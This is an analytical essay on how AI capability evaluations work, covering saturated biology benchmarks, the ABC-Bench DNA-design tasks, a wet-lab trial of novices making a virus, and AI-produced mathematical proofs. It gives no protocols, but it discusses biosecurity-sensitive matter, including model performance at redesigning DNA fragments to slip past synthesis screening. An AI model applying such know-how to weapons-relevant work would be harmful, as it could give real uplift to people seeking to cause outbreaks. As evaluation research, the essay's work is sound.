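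The same study found that three separate factors explained most of the differences between models, so a single measure of ability would have been too crude. The same is probably true in biology, where a model might improve on a laboratory-automation task because it writes better code, with no change in its knowledge of biology.

The curve also never reaches zero, so "could not do before" can only mean "very rarely did before". In the example, the older model would have a 79 percent chance of answering the hard question correctly at least once in five independent attempts, slightly better than the newer model's chance on a single attempt.

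### Saturated public tests and opaque private ones

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) describes the same loss of ability to tell models apart across AI benchmarks generally. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) applied item response theory to 11 general benchmarks and found that the hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1, while DeepSeek-V3's ability on the same scale was well above 3. With a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 3 would answer a question of difficulty 1 correctly 88 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 is now far behind the frontier, so the problem has presumably become worse.

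Epoch AI raised this problem for biology in June 2025, after reviewing the evaluations of eight AI companies. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the public sets, but two years later they scored clearly above them and close to perfect on most. Some of these sets also imitated an attacker's work poorly. In one, models have to find errors that the test's designers put into published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version.

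The private tests allowed few comparisons between models, because companies rarely ran one another's tests and described most of them so briefly that outsiders couldn't tell what they measured. Epoch AI gives the example of o4-mini, an OpenAI model it considered broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4. Outsiders couldn't say how people would have done with o4-mini in Anthropic's planning trial. The public tests did allow comparisons, but they left little room for higher scores, which the private tests may have had.

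Epoch AI adds that a low score on these tests is reassuring but a high one is ambiguous, so evaluators lose that reassurance as models approach the maximum score.

Ellison and colleagues found that the hardest questions still separate models. Epoch AI named the Virology Capabilities Test as an exception to the saturation of biology tests. This SecureBio test has 322 questions about why virology experiments go wrong, and many depend on practical knowledge that is hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities.

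*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reports that the top score on the virology test's text-only questions rose more than fourfold between November 2022 and April 2025, by which time OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as experts. In May 2026, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* put the latest models at 55 to 61 percent, about level with teams of top virologists, which leaves room for further gains. But *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had already matched the median virologist. A 2026 model that "beats experts" on this test is therefore doing much more often what models could already do two years earlier.

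Evaluators can also make a test harder without requiring more obscure knowledge. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents, meaning language models that can use software and carry out tasks in several steps. Many scored near 80 percent when asked which biological software suited a given function. All seven did worse when given a realistic design problem and left to work out which function they needed. Agents often refused these questions, but refusals don't explain the whole drop, because models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse.

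No one may know whether a very hard question has an answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that 23 questions in BioMysteryBench, Anthropic's test of biological data analysis, were not solved by any expert who tried them. Anthropic had already removed four flawed questions and acknowledged that it didn't know whether the remaining 23 were solvable. All models fail a broken question, so in a statistical analysis it can easily look like a question at the edge of what models can do.

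The reply also addresses only half of Epoch AI's criticism. Better statistics can find the informative questions in a public benchmark, but they don't help with a private test whose questions and results outsiders can't see.

### A mistake that newer models stopped making

RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) gives a clearer example of a new ability. It compares eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one practical task, designing short pieces of DNA that a benchtop machine could make and that would then join into a longer sequence. One target was the gene for a harmless fluorescent protein that biologists use as a marker, and the other was a segment of an influenza virus.

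Models released before GPT-5, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, consistently left out one conversion that the joining method requires. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a summary from the University of Virginia, explains that this omission would have kept the pieces from assembling correctly. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro avoided the mistake, and their designs reliably passed every check, including expert review.

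This is more useful than a difference in average scores because it identifies what changed. It also shows how a benchmark could exaggerate the change. Item response theory normally assumes that a model's answers to different questions are independent once its ability is taken into account. A benchmark with 50 design tasks of this kind would break that assumption. The older model might fail all 50 and the newer one pass them all, even though the newer model had learned only one thing.

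The mistake wasn't a firm limit on the older models either. All eight produced biologically coherent designs in at least some attempts. Researchers made a fluorescent-protein sequence that an agent running on o3 had designed and put it into bacteria, which glowed green under ultraviolet light. Either o3 sometimes avoided its usual mistake or someone corrected it, which takes only a few lines of code.

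So the gain from the newer models depends on the user. A molecular biologist who knows to check for the mistake would lose little by using o3. A novice might not notice the mistake until the pieces failed to join, and might still not understand why they failed. The study did not test people working with the models, so it can't show how often a novice would catch the error.

Refusals also limited the comparison. Claude Opus 4, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused every request involving influenza, and o3 and Opus 4 refused about half of the requests for the harmless protein. The researchers did not seriously try to get around these refusals, and they warn against treating them as effective protection.

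### ABC-Bench

The Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, or ABC-Bench, tests a wider range of practical work, and its results for models from 2025 and 2026 can be compared with those of human experts. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models three tasks, with ten runs per task. The models had to design DNA fragments, redesign fragments so that DNA suppliers' screening systems would not recognise them, and program a laboratory robot to assemble DNA.

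The experts had PhDs in biology or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of Python programming experience. They had up to five hours per task, could not use AI, and spent 175 hours in total. A perfect score on each task is 1.

| Task | Mean expert score | Results for the models | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design DNA fragments | 0.33 (12 experts) | Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score | Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 refused more than half the time |
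| Redesign fragments to avoid screening | 0.22 (13 experts) | The models' weakest task | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 always refused; Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the time |
| Program the robot | 0.20 (9 experts) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had perfect scores | Only GPT-5.4 ever refused |

Liu and colleagues report that every model they tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. But the scores exclude refusals, so Opus 4.6's perfect score on fragment design comes from fewer than half of its attempts. On the screening task, three of the newest models have no score.

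That gap in the data is unfortunate, because the screening task is probably the best of the three for comparing model generations. Published methods cover the other two tasks well, and some models already have perfect scores on them. The screening task has no published method, so it requires more original thinking. Developers could fill the gap by testing model versions without safeguards.

The models' win over experts is also less impressive than it looks. All three tasks involve programming, and SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the experts fell behind most consistently on coding. They were most competitive on the screening task. Their scores varied a lot, perhaps partly because their motivation differed, since each received a flat $200 per task. A well-funded team could pair a biologist with a programmer and might do much better than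 either alone.

The models' scores can mislead too, because they depend on how testers use the model. In June 2025, Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini-high to program a real robot. A human assistant ran its scripts and returned any error messages, and the model usually fixed each error on the first try. All three experiments assembled the DNA correctly, a better record than in the simulated test. The researchers think the model did worse in that test because, without an assistant, it didn't always check its work, even though it had a simulator. Its simulated score therefore underestimated what it could do with an assistant who passed on error messages, which required no biological expertise.

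### Why models alone often beat the novices who used them

All these comparisons measure models rather than uplift, which is how much models help people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on eight sets of computer-based tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and ABC-Bench. Ten participants without a scientific background worked through the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without language models. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with or without models. Participants given models could use several from mid-2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

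Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Even the lower end is a large effect. But *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary that its author drafted with AI assistance, points out that accuracy rose only from about 5 percent to about 17 percent, so novices with models still got most answers wrong.

Another objection in the commentary is that only one of the eight task sets, a long virology design problem, was really dual-use. If so, it is less alarming that 89.6 percent of participants in the model condition reported little difficulty with safeguards, because harmless questions rarely trigger them. The objection seems too strong for the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio wrote to cover practical knowledge relevant to producing viruses, but it is fairer for the general biology and science questions.

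Zhang and colleagues had scores for experts without AI on four task sets, and novices with models did better than those experts on three of them. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result doesn't show that a novice with a model is generally as capable as an expert.

The stranger result is that models working alone often scored higher than novices who had access to them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to novices not getting the best out of the models, and some simple arithmetic shows how that can happen. Let *m* be the share of questions that the model alone gets right, *k* the chance that a user obtains and keeps a right answer when the model can give one, and *c* the chance that the user gets the question right when the model would not. The user's score is

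*mk* + (1 − *m*)*c*

Suppose that *m* is 44 percent, roughly what o3 would score on the Virology Capabilities Test at twice the expert level, and that *c* is 5 percent, about what novices managed without a model. The model gets 56 percent of the questions wrong, and the user corrects 5 percent of those, a gain of 2.8 points. To score higher than the model, the user must lose fewer than 2.8 of the model's 44 points, or about 6 percent of its right answers. That is hard for someone who can't tell which answers are right and may be getting different answers from several models.

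Many questions required participants to identify every correct statement in a list, so a novice who rejected just one of a model's correct judgements could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Some novices may also never have seen the right answer, because they used a weaker model or asked a poor question.

Hindustan Times reports that novices using models scored 28 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 55 to 61 percent for the latest models. Much of that gap reflects differences between model generations, because the novices used models from mid-2025. The gap between the novices and o3, which scored about 44 percent, is about half as large but still substantial.

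A higher score for a new model therefore doesn't translate directly into more uplift. If novices keep discarding right answers, they will get only part of the gain. Uplift could also rise without a new release if people learned when to trust the model they already use. Zhang and colleagues' study can't separate these effects. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11 percent of participants used it, and its arrival had no significant effect on the results.

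All eight task sets also tested only work done on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a physical laboratory trial with models from the same period, in which 5.2 percent of novices with access to models completed the work, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet.

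## The laboratory trial in which language models did not help novices

The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to work out how to do the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other also had the best language models then available. The group with models did no better on the main measure, although benchmarks had suggested that the models would help a lot. On one benchmark, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the trial, o3 had already outscored 94 percent of virology experts on laboratory problems in their own specialities.

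### How the trial worked

About four in five participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest from the humanities and other fields. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. The participants were close to the "novice" described in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds, though perhaps slightly less qualified, since most had not finished a degree.

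All 153 participants took a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and language models. Each group had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet-only group. Neither group could email or message anyone for help.

The model group could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and several OpenAI models, including o3 and o4-mini, all without safety classifiers. The researchers added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, for the last five sessions. Participants could switch between models or use several at once. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to a changing set of models, so it can't show whether GPT-5 helped more than o3.

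Participants had five tasks: measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA into a larger molecule (cloning), produce a harmless virus, and measure a quantity of RNA. The researchers stated the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who checked the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

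The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. The researchers registered this measure publicly before the trial started. For safety, the tasks used unrelated materials, so even someone who completed all three had not made a virus from start to finish.

### The results

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The model group usually did a little better on individual tasks.

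| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large in their favour about 6 times in 100. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (80 percent against 62.5 percent) and significant. This result deserves only a little weight, because people who keep attending are not a random sample and the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for it. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

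The trial's paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, also divides the last four tasks into smaller steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps, all except the final step of cloning. This is weaker evidence that the models helped than the count suggests, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has completed the first four, so a few more people getting started in the model group would raise its completion rate at every later step.

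### Why nine completions leave the question open

The model group's success rate on the core tasks was 0.79 times that of the internet group, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The researchers had expected a much clearer result, with success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference reliably. In a separate survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) expected 12 and 27 percent. The tasks were much harder for novices than either the researchers or the survey respondents had thought.

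The trial had so few successes that it would probably have missed even a useful effect. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, the trial would have had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a statistically significant difference. With five completions in the internet group, the model group would have needed about 13 to reach significance.

The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. If 27 percent of people with models could complete the core tasks, as the forecasters predicted, about 21 in a group of 77 should have done so. Only four did, which would be extremely unlikely if the forecast were right.

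To get a more precise estimate, the researchers later combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives probabilities for different sizes of effect. The model allowed for differences in task difficulty and in people's skill. The researchers also assumed that the effects of language model access on different tasks were related, so that tasks with many successes could inform the estimates for tasks with few. For a typical task of this kind, access to language models multiplied the success rate by an estimated 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that access raised the success rate was 85.5 percent.

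For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's success rate of 6.6 percent by the ends of that interval gives a success rate with models between about 4.6 and 15.5 percent. A biosecurity official would probably react very differently to those two figures.

I would not lean heavily on the 1.4.

The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the estimate probably rests mostly on the easiest tasks, cell culture and measuring liquids, where successes were common. It is still the best available summary of the trial, and it supports a modest benefit more than no benefit.

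### Practical skill or wrong advice

Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation for the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. A novice can read that cells should look healthy without knowing what healthy cells look like. If this kind of skill is the main obstacle, written answers will help novices very little, however accurate they become, and the trial's result should hold for later models.

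Some of the participants' reports fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models also came to see them as less helpful, while participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. Keeping cells alive depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and the models seemed to help most with that task. Cloning starts with a problem that a person can solve entirely on a computer, and the researchers had expected models to raise success on it from 58.5 to 85.5 percent, but the model group did slightly worse than the internet group. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior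 authors, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They used the participants' conversations with models and their laboratory notebooks to reconstruct the cloning task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 DNA fragments and find a suitable method for joining them.

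Sixty of the 77 people in the model group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the right fragments with the wrong method, which left only 29 people with a plan that could have worked.

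| Model group, cloning task | Original count | Count from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Failed because of the wrong fragments or method | 4 | 31 |
| Had a plan that could work | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Had a workable plan but failed | 44 | 17 |
| Success rate with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

The two columns have the same number of successes but different explanations for the failures. On the original count, 44 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed had the right plan, so a lack of practical skill appears to explain nearly all of these failures. On the new count, only 17 of the 48 had the right plan, and the other 31 would have failed even with perfect technique.

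This considerably weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation for cloning. If the other 31 had also had workable plans and succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 people (32 percent) in the model group would have completed the task, compared with 18 percent of the internet group.

That is probably too optimistic. The 29 people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful or more able in the lab, so the other 31 might have succeeded less often. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore say only that the hands-on success rate "could be as high as" 41 percent. Counting only the last attempt could also hide some practical failures, since a person might have used the right fragments first, failed through poor technique, and then switched to the wrong ones. The internet group had to make the same choices, so its error rate matters for judging how much of the problem came from the models.

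Practical skill still mattered. Seventeen people failed despite having a workable plan, and only 18 percent of the model group produced the virus, although 69 percent had succeeded at cell culture. Better advice on cloning might not have changed the main result. Of the people with models who completed cloning, a third also completed the other core tasks. If 25 people had completed cloning, the same share would have meant about eight finishing the core tasks, fewer than the roughly 13 needed for a significant result.

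### What better answers from 2026 models show

If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, newer models could help more. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several important mistakes that the 2025 models made. The older models also coped much worse with badly written questions. The researchers conclude that future trials could find more uplift.

This fits RAND's comparison of models on DNA design, in which newer models also stopped making a mistake that was common in older ones. The improvement with badly written questions may matter even more for novices. An expert already knows which details to include in a question, so a model that can answer without those details mainly helps people who don't know to include them.

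But better advice on questions from an old trial doesn't show that novices would do better with new models. In a real conversation, a different answer changes what the person asks next. The person might ignore a correct answer, as many novices apparently did in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, or follow it and then fail in the laboratory. Testing new models only on questions that older ones got wrong also risks bias, because it can reveal improvements but not new mistakes on questions the older models answered correctly.

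Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The evidence suggests that one known obstacle has become smaller, but it doesn't show how many more novices would now succeed.

### Were novices the right people to test?

Some critics of the trial argue that novices are the wrong group to worry about, because experts will benefit from models earlier and are already more dangerous. The claim that experts will benefit earlier is plausible, because they are better at spotting wrong answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives this difference as a possible reason why trained researchers have worked successfully with AI while these novices gained little. In the cloning task, a molecular biologist would probably have noticed a wrong choice of fragments before starting work.

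Whether experts matter more for the overall danger depends on numbers that nobody knows. If *N* people attempt an attack, each with a chance *p₀* of succeeding without a model, and the model multiplies that chance by *r*, the expected number of extra successes is

*N* × *p₀* × (*r* − 1)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 malicious experts each have a 10 percent chance of success and 1,000 malicious novices each have a 0.01 percent chance. If models multiply everyone's chance by 1.4, the experts add an average of 0.4 successes and the novices add 0.04. The models would have to multiply the novices' chance by five for the novices to add as many successes as the experts. With more novices or fewer experts, the novices could easily add more than the experts.

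The argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts, and that companies' thresholds for known weapons, such as OpenAI's High level for biology and Anthropic's CB-1, are about novices. A trial with experts would provide little evidence of whether a model had reached those thresholds. But CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical level concern expert work on novel weapons, so the Active Site trial provides little evidence about them. METR considers trials for that kind of threat essential but much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when the task is original research, and such research needs closer oversight.

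A large effect on novices in the laboratory may not increase danger by as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the risk of a human-caused outbreak. This makes sense if much of the risk comes from people who already have the skills, or if obstacles outside the laboratory still hold novices back.

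The trial's conditions also made success easier than in a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials or hide what they were doing, and some tasks, especially cloning, were simpler than the real work. But a determined attacker could work for longer than 156 hours and might learn to use the models better. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although a photograph might help to diagnose a failed experiment. It isn't clear that more practice would have helped much, since people who used models more heavily, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

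### What it takes to run such a trial

The trial cost $1.9 million, but METR argues that money is not the main reason so few like it exist. LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research questions, cost $2.9 million, although METR puts the Virology Capabilities Test at only about $0.4 million. Staff were scarcer than money, and four of them worked on the trial for more than a year, including the time spent piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants.

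Smaller trials are quicker but can detect only very large effects. *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) describes a three-day exercise with harmless bacteria for ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had laboratory experience. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had OpenAI's o1. Unlike in Active Site's trial, any effect can be attributed to a particular model, because only one was used. But with five people in each group, even four successes against one would not be statistically significant.

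Enlarging the Active Site trial would not be an easy solution either. By the researchers' own standard for statistical power, detecting a 1.4-fold improvement on a success rate of 6.6 percent would take about 1,800 people per group. If half of the people without models succeeded, detecting the same improvement would take only about 100. Researchers repeating the trial could therefore learn much more by measuring intermediate steps that about half of novices complete, as Active Site also suggests. However, success at one step is weaker evidence about the whole process.

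The timing of such trials is harder to fix. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. METR therefore proposes running trials about every six months to check whether the benchmarks companies use in between still predict how much models help people. It also recommends that companies have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, because good classifiers take months to build.

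METR notes that this schedule works only if a company can tighten safeguards after release, which it can't do for an open-weight model. METR also says that adding another model to a trial that is already set up is relatively easy. But comparing that model with its predecessor would require a separate group for each, and the groups would probably need to be large, since the difference between two successive models is likely to be smaller than the difference between a model and no model.

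## Whether newer models help with scientific research

The laboratory trial of novices was slow and expensive, and too few participants succeeded to show how much the models helped. Mathematical results are much cheaper to check because a computer can verify a proof written in a suitable programming language. Evaluators can give several models the same problem and learn within days which ones solved it. Experiments have no equivalent check, so the evidence on laboratory science is weaker.

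Models now score close to the maximum on the hardest tests with known answers. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. But the faulty problems could explain only a small part of the rise.

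### Open problems on a fixed budget

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested models on unsolved problems, because reproducing a known answer adds nothing to mathematics. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of questions, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues. From the 652 that were still open, Bloom picked 68 conjectures that he considered difficult and interesting. A person who solved any one of them could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal.

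Each conjecture was stated in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of a proof. A model had to submit a Lean proof that the conjecture was true or that it was false, and a separate program accepted the proof only if it proved or disproved exactly the statement Bloom had approved. Each model got one attempt per problem, which ended after $300 of computing or 72 hours of work. A pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none.

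Astra solving two problems and Sol solving none is weak evidence by itself that Astra is better. If the models were equally good and solved two problems between them, Astra would solve both about a quarter of the time. Repeated attempts provide better evidence. Epoch AI ran the same version of Astra again on most of the problems, often with more money or a different setup, and its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the combined results.

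| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's success on problems 74 and 126 was clearly not luck. Sol failed both, but it had only one try at each, and a model with a 30 percent chance of solving each problem would fail both about half the time. Astra is probably much more reliable on these two problems, but one failure on each is too little evidence to tell whether Sol can solve them.

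The models' budgets were also less equal than they appear. Companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time of the test, so Epoch AI calculated Astra's spending at Sol's prices and unintentionally let it spend $545 to $572 on each failed attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by leaving out a third solution, to problem 1, which had actually cost $405. The display also overstated how much money Astra had left, which may have changed how it paced its work, and they couldn't correct for that. Some readers may prefer the uncorrected comparison, in which Astra solved three problems and Sol solved none with roughly the same allowance of text.

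Problem 1 is a good example of a success. Every group of numbers drawn from 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different total. With *n* numbers, this doubling pattern makes the largest one 2ⁿ⁻¹. In 1931 Erdős asked whether the largest number in any set of *n* numbers with distinct totals must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra found a construction whose largest number falls below any given fraction of 2ⁿ when *n* is large enough. Bloom worked through the argument and found a more natural way to express it, but mathematicians haven't yet decided how new its ideas are.

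Under the fixed budget, a user can expect a 3 percent chance of success from one attempt at a problem of this difficulty, or about $10,000 per solution. That result doesn't show which problems could be solved for a little more money. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 and solved five problems, which is at least $44,000 per problem, though some of that money went on solving the same problems again. More money didn't help with most of the set. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems, two to five on each, and none succeeded.

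The requirement for Lean probably hides some ability as well. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to rebuild a result that the paper could cite. A model might find the right argument and use up its budget translating it into Lean. Part of Astra's advantage could therefore be that it is better at writing Lean, which would still be an improvement, but a narrower one. The First Proof project avoids this problem by having experts referee ordinary written proofs. For 7 of the 10 problems in its second round, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade, but the people who set the problems had already found short proofs.

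### When someone else already has the answer

Astra had already produced striking results before the Erdős test. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that the model had solved ten open problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI acknowledged failures on other major problems but didn't disclose how many or what they cost. Without the number of attempts, readers can't calculate the success rate, which would be extraordinary if Astra tried 12 problems but close to the 3 percent rate on the Erdős set if it tried 300.

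Other models could also solve at least one of the ten problems that Astra solved. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, cites a report that Sol and Fable later proved the existence of nonsofic groups, a kind of algebraic structure that mathematicians had been unable to show exists. Both models did this in their ordinary chat interfaces. On this account, the main obstacle was that nobody had asked them to try.

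That is probably too generous to the older models. People tried them only after learning that the problem had a solution and that a language model could find it. Someone facing an open conjecture doesn't know whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, or whether the problem is worth another week of work. Sol and Fable evidently had most of the mathematical ability needed, but a rerun after the announcement can't show that a user would have obtained the result from them first.

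### The Navier–Stokes proof and its translation

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger result from an unreleased model it called "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". About 10,000 agents running this model worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They produced a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point at which some quantity becomes infinite and the equations stop describing the fluid. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one.

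*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that the proof covers versions in which an outside force drives the fluid, while most people who speak of the problem mean the version without one. It also cites an outside guess that OpenAI spent about $1 million on computing. If the guess is right, this problem had more than 3,000 times the budget of an attempt at an Erdős problem. The announcement can't show how much of the success came from the newer model and how much from using 10,000 agents, because the same number of Astra agents might also have made progress.

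OpenAI published a 165-page paper and a Lean version, which took another 17 hours to write and check with Astra's help. The main independent check came on 6 October, when Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean code doesn't follow the argument in OpenAI's paper.

They use a school-level example to show how this can happen. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, because it equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave Astra a wrong proof, which used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, and asked for a Lean version. Astra returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors. The software accepted this proof, but it was not the one they had submitted.

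In OpenAI's case, the differences are more technical. At one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives (successive rates of change) of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. At another, the paper and the code use different arguments and reach different bounds on the effect of pressure. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

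So the main theorem looks secure, but the written explanation still needs ordinary review. The difference between four and five derivatives doesn't undermine the theorem that Lean checked, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse that step, because the Lean code doesn't prove the paper's stronger version, which may still be right. Formal recognition will take longer because the Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours*. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

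The result's independence is also disputed. OpenAI began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that their work was on a different set of fluid equations, and that OpenAI acknowledges their result on those equations came first. Even a rumour can help by suggesting which problems are ready to be solved.

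On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper claiming a singularity with no outside force. In the following days, nobody outside their team had reported checking it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) notes that they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

### The 722 manuscripts

After the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Two exceptions were a result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely related to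 the distribution of prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

OpenAI's published figures don't give a success rate for the 4,000 problems. Dividing 722 by 4,000 gives 18 percent, but some families contain several proofs of the same result, and OpenAI published only what it judged significant. Counting the 372 families instead removes those repeats and gives 9 percent, though OpenAI also chose the problems, and nobody outside the company has graded their difficulty.

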